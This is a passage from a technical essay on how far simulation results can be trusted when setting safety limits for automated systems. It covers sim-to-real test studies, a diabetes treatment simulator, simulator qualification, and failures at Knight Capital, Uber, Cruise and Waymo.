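They then chose seven versions and ran them a total of 23 times on a test track with a dummy. Two versions had been unsafe in simulation, and 5 of their 8 track runs were unsafe, including one collision. The other five had been safe in simulation, some of them narrowly, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe. The exception was a near miss at 1.94 metres in a version whose minimum distance in simulation was 5.85 metres.

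The 93.3% agreement on safe runs comes from only 15 runs. Even if they were independent, the true share of unsafe runs among such cases could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence. The track results also varied widely. In one version, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five runs, partly because the dummy had to be started by hand when a timer ran out. Some of the disagreement therefore came from the physical test. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, which helps explain the small sample.

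MazraehKhatiri started with a real drone flight around a cargo container in a car park. A search program changed the size, position and angle of a simulated obstacle until the simulated drone followed nearly the same path. The Fréchet distance between the real and simulated paths, roughly their widest separation when you move along both in order, fell from 6.87 to 1.14 metres with one starting arrangement and from 2.25 to 1.05 metres with another. By a second measure, the match was almost as close as between two runs of the same simulation.

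This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the program was given the flight it had to match. Ten repeated searches found different obstacles that produced similar flight paths, so an obstacle of the wrong shape or in the wrong place could compensate for an error elsewhere in the simulator. A stricter test would fit the simulator to one flight and use it to predict another. In a separate simulated scenario, the program placed a second obstacle so that the drone crashed in 25% of runs and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. MazraehKhatiri ran these cases only in simulation, so nobody knows how often a real drone would crash in them.

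*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes flight tests of faults that researchers had first found in simulation. They ran 11,160 simulated tests of software for search-and-rescue drones, varying the pilot's commands, their timing, and conditions such as wind and satellite reception. After removing three false alarms caused by their own pass/fail rule, they were left with eight faults. They tested six of these on a real six-rotor drone, leaving out one because they could not control satellite reception and another because the drone might crash.

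Four of the six faults found in simulation also occurred in real flight, and in one of those tests the pilot had to take over to save the drone. The other two faults involved the geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. The simulated drone ignored a pilot's command after reaching the boundary, but the real drone obeyed. The real geofence also behaved inconsistently and often reacted earlier than expected. Because a geofence is an operating limit, an operator could not safely use this simulator to decide where to put one. The researchers flew only cases that had failed in simulation, so they did not test for faults that the simulator missed.

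*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) describes tests of a small wheeled robot that used camera images to stay on a track. Researchers tried 60 alterations to these images on the real robot and ran each one twice in simulation, which gave 120 comparisons between simulated and real results.

| Test | Failures in simulation that also occurred in reality | Passes in simulation that were also passes in reality |
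|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car and pedestrian | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 14 of 15 (93.3%) |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 4 of 6 (66.7%) | Not tested |
| Wheeled robot | 58 of 61 (95.1%) | 31 of 59 (52.5%) |

For the wheeled robot, simulated failures reliably predicted real ones, but simulated passes predicted real passes little better than chance. The car showed the opposite pattern. The percentages depend heavily on which cases the researchers picked, and the robot's real track had tighter turns than its simulated one, which probably caused some of the extra failures. A tester therefore has to measure how far to trust simulated passes on their own system and scenarios, rather than take a general figure from studies like these.

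### Which design is safer and how often it fails

A simulator can rank two designs correctly by safety but still misestimate how often each one fails. Suppose it predicts 4 collisions per million encounters for one robot and 8 for another, and the true rates are 12 and 24. The ranking is correct, but if the limit is 10 per million, both robots pass in simulation even though their true rates exceed it.

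Ranking designs correctly in simulation is often easier than predicting how well each will perform, because the simulator's errors affect all of them. If the simulated floor has too much grip, for example, two robots being compared will both seem to brake better than they really would. The same applies to two settings of one robot, so a simulator may correctly show that a 5 m setting is safer than a 4 m setting without showing that either is safe enough.

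Recent tests of robot arms and similar machines mostly support this. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes a simulator that learned from data to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each movement. Its ranking of eight control programs almost matched the ranking from tests on real robots, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means identical order. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated and real tests ranked three control programs in the same order on two tasks, placing a block in a bowl and packing fruit. However, the simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points too low in all but one case. A robot that succeeds 80% of the time in simulation might succeed 87% or 94% of the time in reality, so an owner could not tell from the simulation whether it met a 90% standard.

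Simulators can also overestimate performance. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. Simulators don't always rank control programs correctly either. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), the rank correlation for five control programs was only 0.60 on a measure that compares every pair. If there were no ties, the simulator ordered eight of the ten pairs correctly. All these robots fail often enough for researchers to count failures in a modest number of trials, so the results don't show how well a simulator estimates a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

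The ranking of two designs can reverse between simulation and reality when they depend on different parts of the simulator. In a 2025 study, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two driving programs on the model car. One steered using a camera and a single neural network, while the other found obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor and planned a path around them. The researchers placed one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. They also tested the camera program in an unfamiliar room.

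| Test method | Camera program, obstacles near a bend | Depth-sensor program, obstacles near a bend | Camera program, unfamiliar room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 0 of 5 runs failed | 4 of 8 failed | 3 of 3 failed |
| Full simulation | 5 of 5 failed | 0 of 8 failed | 0 of 3 failed |
| Real car with simulated sensor data | 5 of 5 failed | 2 of 8 failed | Not tested |
| Real car with virtual objects added to real sensor data | 0 of 5 failed | 4 of 8 failed | 3 of 3 failed |

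Near the bend, the depth-sensor program did better in the simulator, but the camera program did better on the real car. In the real runs, the depth-sensor program failed four times in eight and the camera program never failed in five, a sample small enough that the difference could be due to chance. But chance is very unlikely to explain why the camera program failed all five simulated runs and none of the real ones.

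To find out why the depth-sensor program failed, the researchers gave it the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so its planning and steering worked and the real failures came from perception. These failures had not appeared in simulation because the simulated sensor data was too clean. Using the real car with simulated sensor data removed the errors in physics but still gave misleading results. Adding virtual objects to real sensor data reproduced the real failure counts in every case, so it is a promising way to test dangerous obstacles without putting anything solid in the car's path. However, the evidence comes from one model car in two rooms, and a full-size car outdoors will face far more varied light and weather.

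The choice of scenarios can also distort a comparison, because a test suite built to expose one design's weaknesses is biased against that design. In an early trial at ANYbotics, a program searched for simulated situations in which one navigation program failed. That navigation program completed 40.3% of the resulting 429 tests, while an improved version completed 71.2%. When the search targeted the improved version instead, that version completed 68.3% of the resulting tests. The improvement was probably real despite the bias.

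### How tuning a limit exploits the simulator's errors

An engineer who looks for the least restrictive limit that passes in simulation is also, without meaning to, looking for places where the simulator is too optimistic. Consider an invented delivery cart that travels at 2 metres per second and takes half a second to react to an obstacle. The simulator assumes a clean floor, on which the cart brakes at 3 m/s². The distance it needs is

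reaction distance + braking distance = 2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 3) = 1.67 m

The engineer sets the stopping threshold at 1.7 m, and the simulated cart always stops in time. On the real floor, which is dusty, the cart brakes at only 2 m/s² and needs 2 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 1.1 m/s. A 3 m threshold copied from an older cart would have left enough spare distance to cover the simulator's error, but the engineer removed that distance by tuning the threshold in simulation.

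Choosing among many designs makes the problem worse. Suppose ten carts all have a true rate of 12 collisions per million encounters, and the simulator misjudges each by a different amount, from 30% too low to 30% too high. The cart that looks safest has a simulated rate of 8.4 per million and passes a limit of 10. In the earlier example of five software versions, one version also looked safe, but only by luck, and more simulated runs would have revealed its true rate. With the carts, even a billion runs would still give 8.4, because the error is in the simulator.

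Small errors also matter more near a limit. In their survey, Lambertenghi and colleagues note that better simulated images may leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error near a braking threshold can turn a pass into a fail. Physical tests are therefore most useful close to the proposed limit. A hundred physical tests at 5 m would give little evidence of whether the cart can stop within 1.7 m.

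### Correcting for the errors

One remedy is to vary the simulator's parameters and accept a limit only if it passes across the whole range. If the engineer measures braking on several floors and finds decelerations from 1.8 to 3.2 m/s², the cart needs 2.11 m to stop in the worst case. The range has to come from measurements, because if the engineer guesses 2.5 to 3.5 m/s², the worst case is only 1.8 m and the cart still hits the obstacle on the dusty floor. Human behaviour also needs to be varied over a measured range. In the ACAS Xu simulations, changing only the simulated pilot's delay and manoeuvres changed the rate of lost separation tenfold.

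Testers can also require a limit to pass in several simulators. If the simulators have different errors, a limit that passes only because of an error in one will probably fail in another. But if every simulator has a clean floor, they will all give 1.67 m. Lambertenghi and colleagues caution that agreement between simulators does not show that their results match physical ones.

A margin based on measured error directly accounts for the difference between simulation and reality. Suppose the engineer stops the real cart 20 times on floors like those where it will work. On average, it travels 0.33 m further than the simulator predicted, with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. If the errors follow a bell curve, a standard table gives a factor of 3.3 for 20 measurements to cover 99% of future stops with 95% confidence. The margin is 0.33 + 3.3 × 0.10, or 0.66 m, which brings the threshold to 2.33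 m.

The engineer then needs physical tests that played no part in choosing the limit or adjusting the simulator. Without them, the simulator may match reality only in the cases used to correct it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a way to combine a small set of physical tests with many simulated ones. In its basic form, the method estimates the real failure rate as

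failure rate in many simulated cases + average of (real result − simulated result) in the paired cases

where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0.

In an invented example, a robot fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated cases. The tester runs another 100 cases both physically and in simulation. Four fail in both, five fail only in reality and one fails only in simulation. The physical failure rate in these cases is therefore 4 percentage points higher than the simulated rate, so the tester corrects the original 4% estimate to 8%. The corrected estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 4.8 points, compared with 5.6 points if the tester had used only the 100 physical results. The gain is small because the simulated and physical results differed in 6 of the 100 cases. If the simulator had predicted nearly every failure correctly, 100 physical tests could have given a much more precise estimate.

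Comparing paired simulated and physical runs works for failures that are common enough to show up in physical tests. If the tolerable rate is 1 in 100,000, testers can't check it this way. They have to measure the parts of the simulation instead, such as braking distances, sensor delays and the share of pedestrians that a camera misses, and then calculate how errors in those parts would change the simulated failure rate. The estimate can still be wrong if testers miss a part that matters.

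### A diabetes simulator that replaced animal trials

Few regulators have trusted a simulator as much as the US Food and Drug Administration trusted one for type 1 diabetes, a disease that destroys the body's ability to make insulin. In an automated treatment system, a sensor measures glucose, a program calculates the insulin dose and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin can lower glucose dangerously, so the program's dosing limits are critical.

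In 2008, the agency accepted a simulator from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova as a substitute for animal trials of these programs. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the simulator contained 300 virtual patients, split evenly among adults, adolescents and children. Equations described how each patient digested food and how glucose and insulin moved through the body. The simulator also modeled errors in the glucose sensor and the pump. *Diabetes Technology* reports that it could simulate a full day of treatment in under two seconds.

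The simulator replaced a stage of testing that came before human trials, but developers still had to show in those trials that their programs controlled patients' glucose. *Diabetes Technology* emphasises that good simulated performance does not guarantee good performance in people. The simulator could test extreme situations, check that a program remained stable and rule out poor designs. It could also reveal problems that ordinary software tests miss. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that tests of separate pieces of code don't show how the whole program interacts with a patient's metabolism.

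The body's response to insulin changes during the day, and glucose often rises in the early morning. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator left out both effects, so a virtual patient had exactly the same glucose response to a meal at breakfast, lunch or dinner. A dosing limit tuned to work after every simulated meal could still have led to the wrong dose at breakfast for some real patients. Simulating more patients would not have revealed the problem, because none of the virtual patients had a daily rhythm.

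A 2017 version added these effects, and its simulated glucose levels over a day closely matched readings from patients' sensors. This is good evidence that the simulator reproduces ordinary days, but it doesn't test how well the simulator predicts rare and dangerous lows under a new dosing program. The size of the virtual population also limits such predictions. If a program treats all 300 virtual patients safely, the 3/n rule only shows that it would fail in fewer than about 1% of similar patients. The standard commercial edition described in *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation* has 30 virtual patients, which raises that bound to about 10%.

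Improvements also don't reach every user at once. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version of the simulator that lacked the daily rhythm, and its authors acknowledged that this could limit what their multi-meal simulations showed. Meanwhile, the simulator's accepted uses grew. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* lists glucose sensors and modified forms of insulin among the treatments for which the agency accepts it in place of preclinical trials. Each new use needs its own evidence, because a model accurate enough for one meal may not be accurate enough for a whole day.

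### Qualifying a simulator

Simulator credibility means documented grounds for trusting a simulator for one stated use. UN Regulation 185 requires carmakers to show that their virtual tests are credible, and UNECE's draft guidance discusses frameworks for doing so. Until recently, carmakers and authorities had no internationally agreed method for judging a simulator.

In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506, which sets out how to qualify a "virtual test environment", here meaning a simulator used to test automated vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that specialists from the University of Warwick and Transport Canada, the Canadian transport department,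 led the work, and that Transport Canada funded the research behind it.

The scheme assesses a simulator at three levels:

- **Performance** concerns the simulator's results, for example whether a simulated car brakes in the same distance as the real one.
- **Development** concerns how its makers built it, for example whether they checked each sensor model and recorded every change.
- **Use** concerns how a tester applies it, for example whether the tests stay within the speeds and weather for which there are physical measurements.

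An assessor needs all three because a simulator can do well at one level and badly at another. The older diabetes simulator could be suitable for testing one meal but not a full day, even though its equations and its makers' methods were the same in both cases. Similarly, a driving simulator that matches a car's braking on dry roads may be unsuitable for choosing a speed limit for snow.

Qualification applies to the simulator, so an authority still has to judge the car. According to Highways News, the scheme can support an application under Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements. Even if a qualified simulator had no errors, a carmaker could make its car look safer by choosing only easy scenarios, assuming that dangerous cut-ins are rarer than they are, or comparing the car with a lenient model of a human driver.

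A qualified simulator may also leave out part of the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey gives the example of virtual tests by Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme. Its procedure compares simulated results with physical tests but allows the simulated car to perceive its surroundings perfectly. The results can therefore support conclusions about how the car steers and brakes once it has detected a hazard, but not about how often it fails to detect one. In the model-car experiment, a simulation with perfect perception would have missed all four of the depth-sensor program's failures near the bend.

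Simulators that learn from recorded data are harder to assess. They may reproduce a recording accurately but become inaccurate when the car does something the recorded driver did not. A representative of Wayve, a self-driving company that helped write the ISO document, welcomed the document and hoped it would expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

Any qualification can also go out of date. A new camera, a software update or a change to the simulator may improve the match with reality in some conditions and worsen it in others. Repeating every physical test after each change would be very expensive, so Lambertenghi and colleagues call for methods that identify which conclusions a change affects. After a change to the brakes, for example, an engineer would have to remeasure stopping distances and recalculate every limit that depends on them, but could probably keep the earlier measurements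 of how far the camera can see.

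## Failures in service that involved a wrong or missing limit

After a serious failure, investigators often publish details that companies otherwise keep private, such as how hard a car's software could brake or which warnings nobody read. Reports on five failures between 2012 and 2026 describe limits that were badly chosen, missing, or not connected to anything that could enforce them.

### Knight Capital's trading system, 2012

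Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, an order router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012 the router began trading shares that no customer had asked for. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, describes the sequence of events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

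Knight had stopped using Power Peg, a part of the router's code, in 2003 but left it on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. In 2012 it wrote new code that reused the switch for turning Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code, and nobody checked the installation.

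When orders with the switch on reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up and kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these trades collected, but nothing stopped the router when the account went over it. Staff had to notice the problem on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. A separate limit stopped the router from trading too far from the market price but did not cover these orders.

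If the positions built up at a steady rate, the account passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic cut-off at $20 million would have triggered after about eight seconds, and Knight would have lost about $1.4 million if the ratio of loss to position had stayed the same. The exact limit therefore mattered much less than connecting it to the router.

Testing the new code on a correctly prepared server would not have revealed the fault, because the seven updated servers worked properly. The SEC points out that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. Knight could also have run a stress test with a simulated router that sent orders endlessly, and measured how long it took for something to stop it. That test would have exposed the missing cut-off even if nobody knew about Power Peg.

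Knight had some warning. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks went on using test data after a weekend exercise. It corrected that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. Before the market opened on the morning of the failure, an internal program sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which started Power Peg on those too.

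Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to pay $12 million and had to hire a consultant to review how it installed software and linked its capital limits to the orders it sent. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of automated orders.

Since January 2018, the EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to stress-test their systems every year with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Automatic checks must block orders whose price, value or volume is too large. A throttle must switch the trading system off after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms also need a "kill" function that cancels all their unexecuted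 orders at once.

Testing at double the volume would probably not have revealed Knight's fault, because it was triggered by a switch on certain orders rather than by heavy traffic. The throttle addresses this kind of failure directly, but each firm chooses how many repetitions to allow. A limit that is too high lets losses grow before the throttle acts, and one that is too low interrupts ordinary trading on busy days. A firm could compare candidate limits by replaying recorded trading days with and without a simulated fault.

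### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

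| Time before impact | Speed | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | The software detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | 45 mph | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 s | 44 mph | The software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | Steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second wait begins |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | The wait ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
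| 0.02 s | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of the woman's earlier movement, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The limits took effect in the last 1.2 seconds. Uber had capped braking at 7 m/s², although the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. It had also capped jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, at 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either cap, the software waited one second before acting. It then braked up to the caps only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

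Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the wait because of false alarms, in which the car might brake or swerve violently for a nonexistent hazard. Uber relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. But the software did not alert the operator when the wait began, and the alert it gave 0.2 seconds before impact came too late for anyone to react.

The jerk cap also delayed full braking, because under it the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum deceleration that Uber allowed. A rough calculation from the NTSB's timeline suggests that if the car had started braking immediately but kept to both caps, it would still have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph. With the jerk cap at 20 m/s³, the value Uber later adopted, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph. An engineer who changed only the wait in testing could have concluded that it made little difference.

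Volvo and Uber both simulated the crash afterwards. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. Volvo simulated the crash with that system turned on, using 20 variations of the woman's path. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, also ran track tests with a dummy pushing a bicycle. In those tests, the Volvo system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car considerably. Uber simulated its own software from September 2018 and found that it would have braked more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash. Uber's result is weaker evidence because the company had revised the software after studying this crash.

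Before the crash, Uber had good reason to simulate someone crossing away from a crosswalk. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely met such pedestrians and were trained to handle them. But a simulation that gave the software the correct label for every object would have missed the classification problem. One that assumed the operator always watched the road would have missed the danger too, because the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. The real operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving.

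The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber removed the wait, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of an impact, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also put a second person back in each car and lowered the top test speed from 45 to 25 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the wait, but that result applies only up to 25 mph.

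### Cruise's response after a collision, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her at about 19 mph and stopped on top of her. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

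The faulty limit was the rule for choosing between staying still and pulling over. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose according to who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Staying still protects anyone near the car, while pulling over gets the car out of traffic. Cruise later released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The public version, Cruise (2024), blacks out many details of how the software judged severity, so outsiders can't tell how the company chose the boundary between the two responses.

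Exponent found that the software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, for which the set response was milder: pulling over. The woman was so close to the car that its laser sensors detected only her raised leg. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but a map error made the software search for another place. The taxi finally stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

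The map error may explain why such a failure was rare. With a correct map, the taxi would probably have stayed where it was even after misjudging the impact. A test of the collision software with a perfect map could therefore have missed the danger, as could a test of the map without a collision.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the taxi should at least have needed a remote worker's permission before it moved. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but that it was already moving by then. They could have helped only if the software had required the taxi to wait for them.

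After the crash, Cruise searched its driving records and ran extensive simulations for about three weeks. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over 5 million miles in total. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is between 5% and 39%, so Cruise could easily have driven that far without discovering the problem.

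Cruise evidently had simulation tools that could investigate the failure, but it needed a reason to simulate a person lying under the front of the car. According to Koopman, staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian in this crash. However, a tester could have used a simpler stress test that didn't require imagining the Nissan's involvement. The test would place a person at many positions around and under a stopped car and count any movement by the car as a failure. The simulator would also have to reproduce the blind areas close to the sensors, or the software would detect the person too easily.

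Cruise recalled the software on its 950 driverless systems. It installed an update on its supervised test cars and planned to do the same for the driverless fleet before returning it to service. The company reported that, with the update, the taxi would have stayed still in the October crash. This shows that the update handles the one case it was written for, but not that the car would choose correctly after other collisions. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet across the country, so little evidence from service followed. When NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, closed its investigation, it recorded in its *ODI Resume* (2025) that Cruise had gone out of business.

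### Waymo's requests for help in a power cut, 2025

Koopman's remedy for the Cruise failure, having the car wait for a person's permission, depends on someone being free to answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of them waited in the road and added to the congestion.

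*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. Those stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told a state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". A filing by San Francisco lists three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, as well as long waits for emergency dispatchers. The city cautions that its records are incomplete.

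The escalation threshold here was the point at which a car asks for confirmation. Waymo said it had set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. A cautious threshold suited a small fleet because each car that asked could get a quick answer, but a larger fleet could send far more requests at once at the same threshold.

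The earlier calculation of helper load suggests that a simulation of one car at one dark junction would have made the threshold look safe. Waymo would have had to simulate the whole fleet and switch off more and more traffic lights until the queue of requests kept growing. It could have estimated the rate of requests from the smaller power cuts. The result would still have been uncertain, because gridlock and police officers directing traffic may have made cars send requests more often than before.

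Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was a failure of operational management, not software. The distinction matters less when choosing a threshold, because the right value depends on both the software and the number of helpers. Koopman also argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should now require proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, block roads and disrupt phone networks at the same time, so a test based only on the December power cut would be too easy.

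Waymo paused its service during the power cut and told its cars to pull over. Afterwards it began sending cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised to improve its emergency procedures. If the cars ask for fewer confirmations, the queue will be shorter, but they will cross more junctions without confirmation. Waymo therefore has to check that reducing delays has not increased collisions.

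### Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones, 2026

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban covers Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing. According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), the DMV acted because three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

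Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the construction closure. The DMV was concerned because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones even after the company had taken corrective action and accepted restrictions.

Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was its second halt to freeway rides in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

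By entering closed lanes, the cars left their operational design domain, the conditions in which they may drive. A rule against entering closures does not help if the software fails to recognise one. Waymo has not explained publicly how its cars decide that a lane is closed or what evidence makes them stop, so nobody outside the company can say whether a threshold was too loose or the cars failed to detect the cones and signs.

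Simulation would have been easier after the first incidents than before, because Waymo could have replayed its recordings with the cones, signs and lorries in different positions and checked whether the cars stayed out of the closure each time. It may have done this with variations that covered too few of the closures its cars later met, or it may have tested its corrections only on the recorded closures, which would be the same kind of narrow repair that Knight made in 2011. The public accounts don't show which.

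The ban is itself a broad operating limit. It bars the cars from all freeways to keep them out of freeway construction zones, even though they drove many freeway miles without trouble. But the DMV could enforce it without waiting for anyone to find the software fault. Waymo says it is working with the state to resume freeway driving.

### Hindsight and the failures nobody reports

These cases don't show that a simulation would have prevented each failure, because investigators already know which scenario will reproduce it. Suppose that before launch an engineer has time to study only 1,000 of 50,000 scenarios that all look equally plausible. The chance of picking the one that later causes an accident is 2%.

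It is fairer to judge each company by what it knew at the time. The case for earlier testing is strong for Uber, whose operators regularly met people crossing away from crosswalks, and for Knight, which had already lost millions to mistaken orders. It is also strong for Waymo after the first incursions into construction zones. The case is less clear for the power cut, because smaller ones had gone well, although that success depended on having few requests. Cruise had the least warning. A general test for people close to a stopped car would still have been reasonable, but it is easier to think of that test now than it was in 2022.

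Case reports are good evidence that a type of failure can happen, but they don't show how often it does. Uber's data from one well-documented crash show that a limit meant to prevent false alarms can delay braking in a real emergency. Estimating how often this happens would require the number of times the same limit operated without harm, including the false alarms it prevented, and companies rarely publish those figures. The regulator's file on Cruise lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians and five collisions, but not the number of pedestrians the cars passed without conflict.

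The five cases also can't show how many failures advance testing prevented. When a simulation reveals a dangerous limit and an engineer corrects it before launch, there is no accident and usually no public report. Companies could fill part of this gap by publishing the limits they changed before launch and the simulated failures that led to each change. Some of those failures would never have happened in service, though. When researchers ran flight tests for six drone faults they had found in simulation, two did not occur on the real aircraft.

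## Setting limits in advance or correcting them in service

Knight, Uber, Cruise and Waymo all changed how they limited their systems after something had gone wrong. One lesson is that companies should set limits before launch. Another is that they can learn which limits are wrong only by operating the system. Most systems have some limits set in advance and others corrected in service. The Matternet drone had a height cap from its first flight, while the FAA relaxed its requirements for the pilots after two years of good results. People disagree about which limits must be set before the public is exposed to a system, and how much evidence is needed to set them.

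### The case for settling limits first

A company can reverse a wrong payment or restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't undo a death or take back a confidential document that strangers have copied. If the first failure could be irreversible, a company that plans to learn from failures is accepting at least one such loss.

The same software fault can also occur many times before anyone corrects it. Suppose a fault occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving. In a single prototype driven ten hours a day, it would appear about once in 2.7 years. In a fleet of 10,000 such cars, it would appear ten times a day, and if the company took two days to find the cause and switch the feature off, the fault would have occurred 20 times. Knight's router ruined the firm financially in 45 minutes.

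Another objection is that pedestrians who cross in front of an experimental car haven't consented to the test, whereas its passengers at least chose to get in. Unlike patients in a drug trial, these pedestrians sign no form and can't withdraw from the street, and they usually gain nothing from the test.

Advance limits can be needed even when firms are liable for the harm they cause, because a firm can't pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell explained this problem in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Suppose a firm worth $20 million runs a system with a 1% chance each year of causing $200 million of harm. The expected harm is $2 million a year, but the firm can lose at most $20 million, so its own expected loss is only $200,000 a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $500,000 a year would be worthwhile for society, but it would cost the firm more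 than it saved. Shavell argued for using liability alongside regulation, because firms usually know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of reducing them.

The last argument for setting limits before testing is that pressure to launch can influence limits set afterward. A company that fixes its limit at 10 collisions per million encounters and then measures 12 has to admit that the system failed. If it picks the limit after the test, with a launch date announced and staff hired, it can find reasons why 12 was acceptable all along, even if everyone involved is honest.

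### The case for learning in service

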